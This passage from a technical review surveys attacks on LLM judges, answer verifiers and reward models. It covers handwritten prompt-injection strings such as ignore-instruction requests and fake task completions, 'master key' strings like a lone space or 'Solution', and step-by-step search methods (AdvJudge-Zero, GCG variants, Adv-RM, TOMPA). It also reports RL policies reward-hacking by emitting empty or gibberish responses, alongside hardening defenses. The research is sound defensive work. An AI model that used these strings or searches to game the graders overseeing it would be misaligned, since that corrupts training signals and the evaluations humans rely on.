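In the latest version, the handwritten Combined Attack ranked first on every measure for all four judges in the main comparison. It joins several simple tricks, such as a request to ignore the earlier instructions and a fake completion of the task. It succeeded in 94.6% of attempts when the judge graded one response and 51.1% when it compared two. The rewriting attacks did best among the attacks found by search. Al Masoud and colleagues also remark that the handwritten attacks in RobustJudge were disproportionately effective for their simplicity.

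The first version's detailed results on translation tell more about token searches. These are averages over four judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Attack | Type | Success rate | Mean change in grade, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Rewriting by a model | 94% | +4.9 |
| AdvEval | Rewriting by a model | 94% | +4.4 |
| Combined Attack | Handwritten | 86% | +3.4 |
| Fake reasoning | Handwritten | 70% | +2.1 |
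| GCG | Token search | 67% | −1.3 |
| Greedy word search | Word search | 67% | −1.2 |
| Null-model attack | Token search | 66% | −0.6 |

The last three attacks had success rates of about two-thirds, but on average they lowered the grade. Because Li and colleagues adjust for changes in quality, a string that lowers a response's grade by one point still counts as a success if the quality measure falls by more than one point. This is a reasonable way to test whether the judge penalizes damage enough, but such a success doesn't help an attacker who wants a higher grade.

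Even an empty response had a success rate of 96% and raised the average grade by 3.5 points. Some of these figures may therefore reflect how the judges or the test program handled odd input, so a tester should read a sample of the judge's replies before trusting the results.

The low rank of token searches in RobustJudge is consistent with their success in the null-model experiments. All the searched attacks in RobustJudge had fixed budgets, and some of the strings came from a search on a different model, so the ranking partly measures how well strings transfer between models. Zheng and colleagues searched directly against each judge they attacked, for thousands of steps with the Llama judges. RobustJudge is good evidence that a handwritten forgery is the better choice for an attacker with few queries or no access to the target, but it does not show what a long search against the target could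 achieve.

### The judge, its prompt and its defenses

RobustJudge found that newer and larger judges were not consistently safer. Across seven attacks, the average success rate was 82.8% against GPT-5 and 71.3% against GPT-4o, though the attacks typically raised GPT-5's scores by only about 1.2 points out of 10 after adjusting for quality. Against gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model, attacks succeeded 92.1% of the time and raised scores by about 2.6 points. The lowest success rate, 62.3%, was against JudgeLM-13B, an older model trained specifically for judging.

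The wording of the judge's prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. A forged completion of the task fooled Mistral-7B in 37.5% of comparisons under one common template and 96.3% under another, from Arena-Hard. With the same attack, Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate ranged from 0% to 73.3% across templates. Its safest template was the worst for Mistral-7B, so a robustness result applies only to the judge and prompt tested.

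Li and colleagues also used a search to defend the judge. Starting from the Arena-Hard template, with OpenChat-3.5 as the judge, they divided the prompt into six parts, such as the role, the criteria and the request for an explanation, and changed one at a time to find the version that best resisted the forged completion. With the resulting template, Mistral-7B's failure rate for that attack fell from 96.3% to 14.2%, but the Combined Attack still succeeded in 38.3% of comparisons. On OpenChat-3.5, the new template's average failure rate over three attacks was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Arena-Hard template. Developers should therefore test such a template on their own judge before adopting it.

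Most defenses that change only the prompt or its formatting did not help. Without a defense, attacks on translation grading succeeded about 60% of the time. Marking the response with delimiters, repeating the instructions after it and warning the judge about manipulation all left the rate between 61% and 64%. Re-tokenization, which breaks words into different tokens at random, cut it to 16.8%. In principle, re-tokenization should work well against optimized sequences, because they depend on exact tokens. But it also disrupted the grading of honest responses, preserving only about 30% of the judge's normal performance by Li and colleagues' measure.

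### A test on a commercial judge

Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a grading service that Alibaba Cloud sells, and a second version called PAI-Judge-Plus. Both return scores from 0 to 10 for five qualities and an overall score, so the attacker has score-only access. The researchers could not see the underlying models, the prompts or any filters.

The handwritten attacks barely changed the scores. In a rewriting search, Qwen2.5-7B revised a flawed response using the returned scores, but this did not reliably raise them. When the researchers added long irrelevant padding to the rewritten response, both services gave it high scores at some padding lengths, including an overall score of about 8, even though the errors remained.

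In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues described an effect that grew with the length of the padding. In the latest version, they call the test a case study of a single response and report that the scores rose and fell as the length changed. At two lengths, PAI-Judge-Plus gave the padded response an overall score of only about 1. The test shows that irrelevant text can change these services' scores substantially, but one response can't show how often an attacker would succeed. Li and colleagues reported the problem to the PAI-Judge team before publishing.

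## Short ordinary strings drawn from the judge's own predictions

An attacker can sometimes fool a binary verifier without a search. Zhao and colleagues discovered this by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and supplied the reward. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94% of the trained model's responses were the same two-word heading, which would normally introduce reasoning, with nothing after it. Most of the rest were similar openers. The verifier marked about 90% of these responses correct.

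### Ten hand-picked strings

Zhao and colleagues then listed ten strings, which they call master keys. Four are a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. Three are English phrases that might open a solution, and three are the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Each string served as the whole response, so every Yes from the judge was a false positive. The roughly 18,000 questions came from five test sets. GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school problems) and AIME (a competition) are mathematical, and the other two cover many subjects.

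| Verifier | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 1.1% | 11.5% |

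Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR are specialized verifiers, which developers fine-tuned to check answers. The others are general-purpose models with a grading prompt.

A judge with a low average false-acceptance rate can still fail often on one string or one kind of question. General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH questions but a comma on only 1.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the ten strings 0.7% of the time on one of the multi-subject sets and 28.2% of the time on AIME. A tester therefore has to try each string on each kind of question.

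Larger verifiers were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest accepted the fewest strings, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The false positive rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model solves the question itself and compares the reference with its own solution instead of with the response.

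One test fits that guess. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Removing the question is also risky there, because a verifier may need the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

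Asking the verifier to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts cut Llama-3-8B's rate on MATH from 85.6% to 42.5%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Fine-tuning worked better. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments No and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The 7-billion-parameter version of the resulting verifiers, called Master-RMs, accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time, even though none of those strings appeared in the added data. On real answers, it agreed with GPT-4o as closely as Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR did, which had the same training without the fragments.

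### How AdvJudge-Zero finds strings

A hand-picked list covers only the weaknesses that its makers thought of. AdvJudge-Zero, the method of Li and colleagues, takes its candidates from the judge's own predictions instead:

1. Sample 50 questions with reference answers from a dataset.
2. Give the judge model one question, followed by a heading under which a solution would normally appear. Leave out the reference answer and the grading instructions.
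3. Run a beam search. Record the 300 tokens that the model finds most probable as the start of the solution. Extend these by one token and keep the 200 most probable results. Repeat up to a length of seven tokens, keeping 100, 50, 25, 10 and finally 5 strings.
4. Put each string into the full judge prompt as the response, together with the question and the reference answer.
5. Compute the logit gap F = z(No) − z(Yes), where z is the logit of each word, and keep the string if F is below zero.
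6. After all 50 questions, rank the strings by the number of questions on which they flipped the verdict. Break ties in favor of the lower average F.

Greedy search, GCG and random search all use the verdict to choose the next change. AdvJudge-Zero uses the verdict only after generating its candidates. It can succeed only if many of the continuations to which a model assigns high probability also fool that model when it acts as a judge.

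The search produces 690 candidates per question, or 34,500 in all, and checks each with a single run of the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. The attacker doesn't need gradients but needs the probabilities of several hundred possible next tokens, not just those of the possible verdicts.

### One flip with numbers

A judge computes the two logits from its final hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that represents the whole prompt. Each logit is a weighted sum of those numbers, so the gap is one too:

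F = w · h

Here h is the hidden state and w is the weights for "No" minus the weights for "Yes". (The formula can also include a constant, which is zero in this example.) Suppose h has only two numbers and w is (2, −1). With invented values for h, three responses to the same question might give:

| Response | h | F | Probability of "Yes" against "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary wrong answer | (2.0, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3% |
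| First candidate string | (1.0, 1.4) | 0.6 | 35% |
| Second candidate string | (0.5, 1.8) | −0.8 | 69% |

The first string closes most of the gap, but the verdict is still No, so the search discards it. For the second string, F is 2 × 0.5 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the verdict flips to Yes and the search keeps it.

Compared with the wrong answer, the second string changed h by (−1.5, +1.3), which lowered F by 4.3. Li and colleagues measured such changes in three models and found that, on average, they pointed slightly against w. Their cosine similarity with w was between −0.08 and −0.18, where −1 means exactly opposite and random directions give almost zero.

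They caution that this finding is descriptive and does not show what caused the flips, because they measured only strings that had succeeded. In the example, a string has to lower F by more than 3.5 to flip the verdict, so a successful string of any kind must move h at least partly against w.

### Results for whole pools of strings

Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose judges with four datasets, which makes 24 pairs. On 22 of them, more than 90% of the wrong responses that the judge had rejected could be flipped by at least one string in the pool. The string replaced the whole response in this test, and Gupta and Joshi treat the result as an upper bound because strings appended to a wrong solution succeed much less often. These are the results on MATH, with the ten master keys for comparison:

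| Judge | Any string in the searched pool | Any of the ten master keys |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.9% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.8% | 75.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| Master-RM | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |

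The two pairs below 90% were Qwen2.5-7B on a multi-subject set (79.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K (69.3%). The ten master keys did much better on the Llama pair, at 99.2%.

Much of the pools' advantage comes from their size. The pool for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH held 936 strings. The top-ranked string alone flipped 32.7% of the responses, the top ten together flipped 61.5%, and the top 70 flipped 71.0%. The ten hand-picked master keys flipped 68.0%, slightly more than the pool's top ten. The top-ranked strings tend to work on the same questions, and the remaining gain comes from hundreds of weaker strings that work on other questions. Individual strings still had a median false positive rate of 30.3% across the judges and datasets.

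The rate for a single string is the relevant figure for a person who can submit only one answer. A model in reinforcement learning produces thousands of responses, and training can reinforce whichever string earns a reward, so the pool's rate is more relevant there.

### The spread among specialized verifiers

Li and colleagues tested the four specialized verifiers at the bottom of the table with strings they had found on general-purpose models. The strings that raised LMUnit-70B's grades came from a 3-billion-parameter model. Omni-Judge's rate ranged from 49.5% to 99.8% across the four datasets, while General-Verifier's never exceeded 3.8%.

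Omni-Judge was vulnerable mainly to strings containing the special markers that separate speakers' turns in a chat. The general-purpose models often predicted such markers, but Omni-Judge did not. When the researchers ran the search on Omni-Judge itself, with its own prompt, they got 526 strings. Of these, 491 contained a correct answer, and the other 35 each worked on only one question. A search limited to Omni-Judge's own predictions would therefore have missed the strings that fooled it most often.

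General-Verifier's low rates are weak evidence that it is robust. Li and colleagues also tried ten handwritten strings that forge a reference answer inside the response, and at least one of them fooled General-Verifier on 32 of 100 MATH questions.

The results for the master keys also conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that a blank space alone fooled General-Verifier on 66.8% of the MATH questions and Omni-Judge on 49.4%. *AdvJudge-Zero* reports about zero for all ten strings together, possibly because Li and colleagues read the verdict from the logits of the first generated token. They confirmed that general-purpose judges put the verdict there, but the standard prompts for these two verifiers instruct them to write other text first. A tester should not rely on the low figures until someone resolves the conflict.

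### Fine-tuning a judge to reject the strings

Li and colleagues also used the strings to make judges harder to fool. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights on 10,000 examples per judge. Half were correct answers in varied wording, labeled Yes. The other half, labeled No, were the strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and strings embedded in text that looked like a solution.

The judge Qwen3-30B was hardened by training on strings found on Qwen models, then tested on strings found on Llama and Gemma models. Its false positive rate on the test pool fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. A later search on two of the original models, with different random choices, produced 3,954 new strings. The hardened judge's false positive rate on these was 10.3%, so the first test somewhat overstated the protection.

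On Omni-Judge, the same recipe eliminated errors on the kinds of strings used in training, but the error rate on strings from other model families rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. The researchers then sorted the 265 training strings into nine kinds, such as chat markers and imitations of the reference-answer heading, and drew equally from each. This lowered the error rate on strings from other model families to 10.0%.

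Variety seems to matter more than the number of strings. Training Omni-Judge on ten strings that covered all nine kinds gave a rate of 4.0%. Training it on the ten top-ranked strings gave 98.2%, far worse than no hardening, and training it on the ten master keys gave 15.0%. However, a varied set of 20 strings gave 12.5% and one of 50 gave 99.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the last result to the set's composition, since most of the added strings belonged to two kinds. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A developer should therefore test a hardened judge on new strings before using it.

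### Training runs with and without a hardened judge

To test whether hardening helps in practice, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (the "policy"), with Qwen3-30B as the judge. Each run used GRPO for 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses to MATH or GSM8K problems. They gave the policy none of the strings, so it had to find the judge's weaknesses itself. They did ten runs with each judge on each dataset and called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

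| Result | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| False positives per run, mean | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| False positives per run, median | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

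The difference is too large and consistent to be chance, but the runs described as "collapsed" varied widely. On GSM8K, one collapsed run had 5,629 false positives, while the other two had 236 and 275, or about 3% of their responses. The figures for correct responses are approximate because the researchers checked correctness by looking for the reference answer in the text.

Of the 13,190 false positives in the 20 runs with the original judge, 11,594 were empty responses, which were not in the pool. A few hundred others resembled the chat-related strings that AdvJudge-Zero had found. In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, then shorter and shorter ones, and by step 170 it wrote nothing. The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty responses in its 20 runs, so the fine-tuning also protected against an exploit that the search had not targeted.

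A hardened judge does not guarantee that the policy learns to solve problems. In two of the ten hardened runs on MATH and one on GSM8K, the average response still shrank to fewer than 30 words by the end, even though the judge accepted few wrong responses.

### Where reward hacking persisted

Reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task, continued in two further experiments on MATH. With the original Qwen3-30B judge and a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, which could solve more of the problems without exploiting the judge, three runs still produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. None of the runs reached the threshold for collapse, and 85% of the accepted responses were correct.

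General-Verifier had the lowest rates in the pool test but the worst results in training. All five runs that used it to supply the reward collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 responses in each were false positives. The verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and when a solution broke off without an answer, it generated one in that reasoning and then accepted the solution.

Omni-Judge, by contrast, had a pool rate of 99.4% on MATH, but runs with the unhardened version did not collapse. The small policy never produced the chat markers that fool the judge, so this experiment can't show whether training on a varied set of strings helps in practice.

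Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a way to predict such differences. They multiply how often the policy produces a string by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per training step, the expected number of rewards per step is

256 × P(policy produces the string) × P(judge accepts it)

A string that appears in 4% of responses and succeeds 60% of the time yields about 6.1 rewards per step. One that appears in 0.3% and succeeds 90% of the time yields only 0.7, so the policy should learn the first one sooner. The policy came to exploit a string in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first string it exploited was the one with the highest product of frequency and success rate. The string with the highest success rate came first in only six.

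Lyu and colleagues had to add the strings to the policy's fine-tuning data, because their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 kinds of string they tracked, and without the added data, the policy learned no exploit within 300 steps. It also learned exploits only on hard problems. Under GRPO, an accepted exploit is reinforced most when the other responses to the same problem usually fail.

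Lyu and colleagues also tested newer judges, which accepted far fewer of these strings. They tried 14 strings, one of each kind. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially one of them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one on 1.5% of 471 problems, another on 0.4%, and the rest never. However, all 14 kinds come from earlier studies, and the team did not search the newer judges for other weaknesses.

### Would a policy produce gibberish?

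Li and colleagues argue that strings found with gradients are the wrong threat to study for reinforcement learning, because a policy would never produce them. Their evidence is the large gap in perplexity between AdvJudge-Zero's strings and 70 three-token strings they made with GCG.

A string of n tokens with perplexity p has a probability of 1 in pⁿ. At a perplexity of 10, a model would produce a given three-token string once in 1,000 responses, or about eight times in a run of 8,000. At a perplexity of a million, the low end for the GCG strings, it would do so once in 10¹⁸ responses, so a policy will not produce a particular GCG string by chance. At a perplexity of 100, the high end for AdvJudge-Zero's strings, the chance is one in a million, so a run of 8,000 responses may not produce some of those strings either.

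The comparison has limits. For each question, the researchers reported only the lowest perplexity in each set of strings, and they measured it with Qwen2.5-7B, not with the policy they trained. Unlike JudgeDeceiver, their version of GCG also had no term to keep perplexity low.

A stronger objection is that policies do learn to write gibberish. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a fine-tuned verifier that checked any answer a rule-based program had rejected. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had learned to exploit the verifier mainly with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text. In one of the collapsed runs in *AdvJudge-Zero*, the policy went through a phase of repeating a fragment of program code more than 30 times, and the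 judge accepted it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to insert increasingly complex code into its actions until the judge accepted them. The developers stopped this by adding a check on style.

Perplexity under the starting model can't rule out such cases, because training changes what the policy is likely to write. Text that is improbable at first can become common if the policy reaches it in small steps and earns rewards along the way. A developer testing a judge before using it for training should therefore include empty responses, repetition and gibberish as well as natural-looking strings.

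Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify, a verifier fine-tuned to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning, and found no reward hacking. They suggest that written reasoning gives an exploit more text to influence. General-Verifier's invented answers fit that explanation, but Qwen3-30B also gives its verdict in the first token, and the training runs that used it collapsed. xVerify's fine-tuning is therefore probably part of why it resisted.

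## Attacking reward models that output one number

Almost any change to a text moves a reward model's score a little, so an attacker who sees the score can compare two failed attempts and continue from the better one, which isn't possible with only a Yes or No verdict. An attacker who also has the model's weights can compute the gradient of the reward directly, without choosing a target verdict and turning its probability into a loss.

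### The reward as a weighted sum

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which computes the logits, with one that outputs a single number. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, write the reward for a prompt x and a response y as

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the final hidden state and w is a fixed list of weights, as in the formula for AdvJudge-Zero's logit gap. Every further increase in the reward helps the attacker, whereas the logit gap only has to fall below zero.

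Replacing a token leaves w as it is and changes h to some new value h′, so

change in reward = w · (h′ − h)

Suppose h has only two numbers, w is (1.5, −0.5), and the current response gives h = (2.0, 1.0) and a reward of 2.5. Three possible swaps might have these effects:

| Swap | New h | Change in h | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.4, 0.6) | (+0.4, −0.4) | 3.3 |
| B | (2.5, 2.5) | (+0.5, +1.5) | 2.5 |
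| C | (1.8, 1.2) | (−0.2, +0.2) | 2.1 |

Swap B changes the hidden state the most but doesn't change the reward. The reward depends only on movement along w, and swap B moves the hidden state at right angles to w.

Each token passes through many layers before it affects h, so the attacker can't find the best token from w alone. An attacker who has the model's weights can use the gradient to choose which token swaps to test, as in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search.

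The formula also suggests a defense. Liu and colleagues collected pairs of a good response and a flawed rewrite, for example one that cites fake authority, and kept the pairs in which the reward model scored the flawed response higher. For each kind of flaw, they averaged the change in h from the good response to the flawed one to get a direction. They then subtracted from w its component along those directions, so that moving h that way would no longer raise the reward. On eight reward models, the edit increased the share of correctly ranked pairs by 15 to 36 percentage points for the targeted flaws.

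All of those flawed responses were readable text, and the edit removes at most four directions out of a thousand or more. An attacker who searched again on the edited model could use any of the remaining directions, so the edit may offer little protection against optimized sequences.

### Following the gradient

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to attack three process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a math problem. Two, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, and the researchers used the last step's score. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

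GCG swaps one token at a time. Tiwari and colleagues instead gave each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and fed the reward model a mixture of embeddings based on those probabilities. Probabilities can change by small amounts, so ordinary gradient steps work on them, but nobody can submit a mixture as text. The search therefore maximizes

average reward of the flawed solutions − λ × entropy

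The entropy of a position is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. The researchers raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, which allowed mixtures of tokens early in the search and pushed it toward single tokens by the end.

They optimized each sequence on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition and tested it on eight from 2025. These are the average rewards on the 2025 problems:

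| Tokens added | Skywork, 1.5B | Skywork, 7B | Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.305 | 0.320 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.261 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.529 | 0.389 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.924 | 0.377 | 0.245 |

The sequences that fooled the smallest model consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "therefore". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the model rewards text that sounds like mathematics. A hand-written list of 100 connecting words would have tested that directly and shown how much the gradients added.

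They conclude that the larger Skywork model is partly robust and that the Qwen model resists the attack entirely. However, some of this apparent robustness may be due to a poor search. On the eight solutions used for the search, the best single token found for the larger Skywork model lowered its reward from 0.287 to 0.222. Testing every token in the vocabulary would show whether all of them lower the reward or the search missed a better one.

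Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the Qwen model by using GRPO to train a small policy, with the model's score as the reward. Within 100 steps the policy had a reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero. It answered every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The gradient attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, where one bad step was enough to keep the score low, but the policy could leave out the mathematics. Resistance to added tokens is therefore no evidence that a reward model will resist a policy that can replace the whole response.

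### Similar searches with and without gradients

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) compared gradient-guided edits with edits that need only the reward model's scores. Their main reward model was a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response that the model already scored above three worse ones, and edited each worse response until it outscored the good one.

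All the attacks used the same beam search, which scored 256 candidates per step, kept the best 16 and stopped after 512 steps. They differed in how they proposed edits:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words at random.
- Gradient-guided swaps use an older method, HotFlip, which estimates the effect of each swap in the same way as GCG.
- Fill-in swaps use a language model trained to fill in blanks, which proposes words that fit the context.

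The table shows the share of responses that ended up scoring higher than the good one. The average number of steps is in brackets, with each failure counted as 512 steps.

| Reward model | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fill-in swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Trained against gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
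| Trained against four attacks together | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

Fill-in swaps succeeded most often and took about half as many steps as gradient-guided swaps, so access to the model's weights gave the attacker no advantage here. But Tamber and colleagues counted any swap that raised the score as a success without checking the quality of the edited text, so some of these swaps may have actually improved the response.

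The lower rows show that a defense against one attack may help little against another. During training, the researchers penalized the model whenever an edited text outscored the original. This made gradient-guided swaps much harder but barely affected fill-in swaps. They also warn that a short search makes a defense look better than it is. Many attackers could run even the longer search, since its 49 steps take about 12,500 scorings.

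Larger reward models were not reliably harder to fool. Among three Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

### Scoring every possible token

When the response is a single token, an attacker can skip the search and score the whole vocabulary. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten leading reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and scored every token as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Gemma. Because the method scores every token, a low maximum score can't result from a poor search.

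The top tokens were mostly sensible. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Llama, scored "freedom" highest. In a related test, Christian and colleagues scored about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had ranked. Five of the ten models gave "Unconditional love" the top score, but one gave it to "Sports bra" and another to the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

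In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. The Gemma-based model's average score was −5.3, and its best token scored about 4.6, roughly seven standard deviations higher. Random guessing would rarely find such a token. The models also tended to overrate common words, even after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. This effect was less consistent.

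Part of the disagreement between reward models comes from their base models. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the preferences for "love" and "freedom" back to the original Gemma and Llama models. They attribute over a quarter of the variation in how reward models rank tokens to the choice of base model. As with learned metrics, checking a suspicious score with a second model is therefore more useful if that model has a different base.

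Exhaustive scoring is impractical for two tokens, because a vocabulary of 256,000 allows about 66 billion pairs. For longer responses, the 2025 study adapted GCG to maximize the reward itself. The original GCG tended to return to sequences it had already tried when they were this short, so the researchers added changes from a later version, Faster-GCG. On the Gemma-based model, the best two-token answer they found scored 9.0 and the best three-token answer 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. Both included the asterisks that mark bold text.

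A search over a longer string, for a similar question without the one-word limit, reached a reward of only 9.7. The resulting string was ungrammatical but still recognizably about the question. Gradient search can therefore raise the reward while staying on topic, at least for short answers to one question.

### Training an attacker on disagreement

An attacking model can learn to write high-scoring responses from scores alone, but a high score doesn't prove that a response is bad. Adv-RM, the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, addresses this with a second reward model. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the attacking policy receives

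- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above a threshold T
- R₁ − C otherwise

T is the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt, and C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse. The researchers standardized all scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ from 8 to 12.

Suppose λ is 10, C is 25 and T is 0:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
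|---|---|---|---|
| Both models score it high | 3.0 | 2.0 | −17 |
| Only the target scores it high | 1.0 | −2.0 | 21 |
| Both models score it low | −1.0 | −3.0 | −26 |

The policy learns to write the second kind of response because, with a large λ, it gains more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's. Its responses therefore only need to pass the threshold.

In a test with small reward models, the method needed both the threshold and the large λ to work reliably. The full method succeeded in 92.9% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the target gave the text an above-average score and a third model, used as a stand-in for human judgment, scored it in roughly the bottom 2.5%. The success rate fell to 16.4% when the two models had equal weights. It fell to zero without the threshold, presumably because the policy could earn a high reward with text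 that both models scored low.

The two small reward models differed only in the random order of their training data. One could still catch text that fooled the other, so some of these weaknesses come from chance in training rather than from the data or design.

The researchers then attacked three large reward models. An attempt succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's response above another response to the same prompt, but a human or a language-model judge preferred the other response.

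| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human annotators judged 50 samples per attack. According to them, the two comparison attacks, synonym replacement and ordinary training continued for too long, succeeded in at most 24% of cases. Llama 405B's low figure for the second target may mean that the attack fooled this judge too, which the researchers warn can happen.

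Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, and the 340-billion-parameter model rewarded text without punctuation. The 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long text with gibberish in the middle.

Training one attacking policy took 12 hours on 16 A100 processors. The training requires no access to the target beyond its scores, but it does require a second reward model that doesn't share the target's errors. If both models overrate the same text, training doesn't reward the policy for writing it.

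The researchers also used the responses to repair reward models. They added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected examples and repeated the process once, after which the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. This shows protection against Adv-RM itself, but the results from Tamber and colleagues suggest that it may not extend to other searches.

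### Gibberish through a fixed remapping

TOMPA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses only the target's score and drops the requirement that the response be readable. Before training, the attacker fixes a table that replaces each token with another. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The attacking policy, an ordinary chat model, writes eight responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The program replaces every token according to the table, which turns the responses into gibberish.
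3. The reward model scores the gibberish as a response to the original prompt.
4. GRPO makes the policy more likely to write the original tokens whose replacements scored well.

Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. With "identity mapping", the policy and the reward model use different vocabularies, and the program looks up the policy's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary. If token 5,000 is "garden" in the policy's vocabulary and a piece of code in the reward model's, the reward model receives the code when the policy writes "garden". With "random permutation", both models use the same vocabulary and the program shuffles it once.

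GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so the policy can learn even when every response is terrible. Suppose four responses score −20, −19, −18 and −15. The average is −18 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the last response gets an advantage of +1.6 and training reinforces it.

Before training, shuffled responses had an average reward of −18.15, and only 1.1% beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. If the attacker had seen only whether a response beat GPT-5, instead of its numeric reward, and successes were spread evenly, about 91% of groups of eight would have contained no success and given the policy nothing to learn from.

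Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested them on 100 new prompts, again with eight responses each. They targeted two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B.
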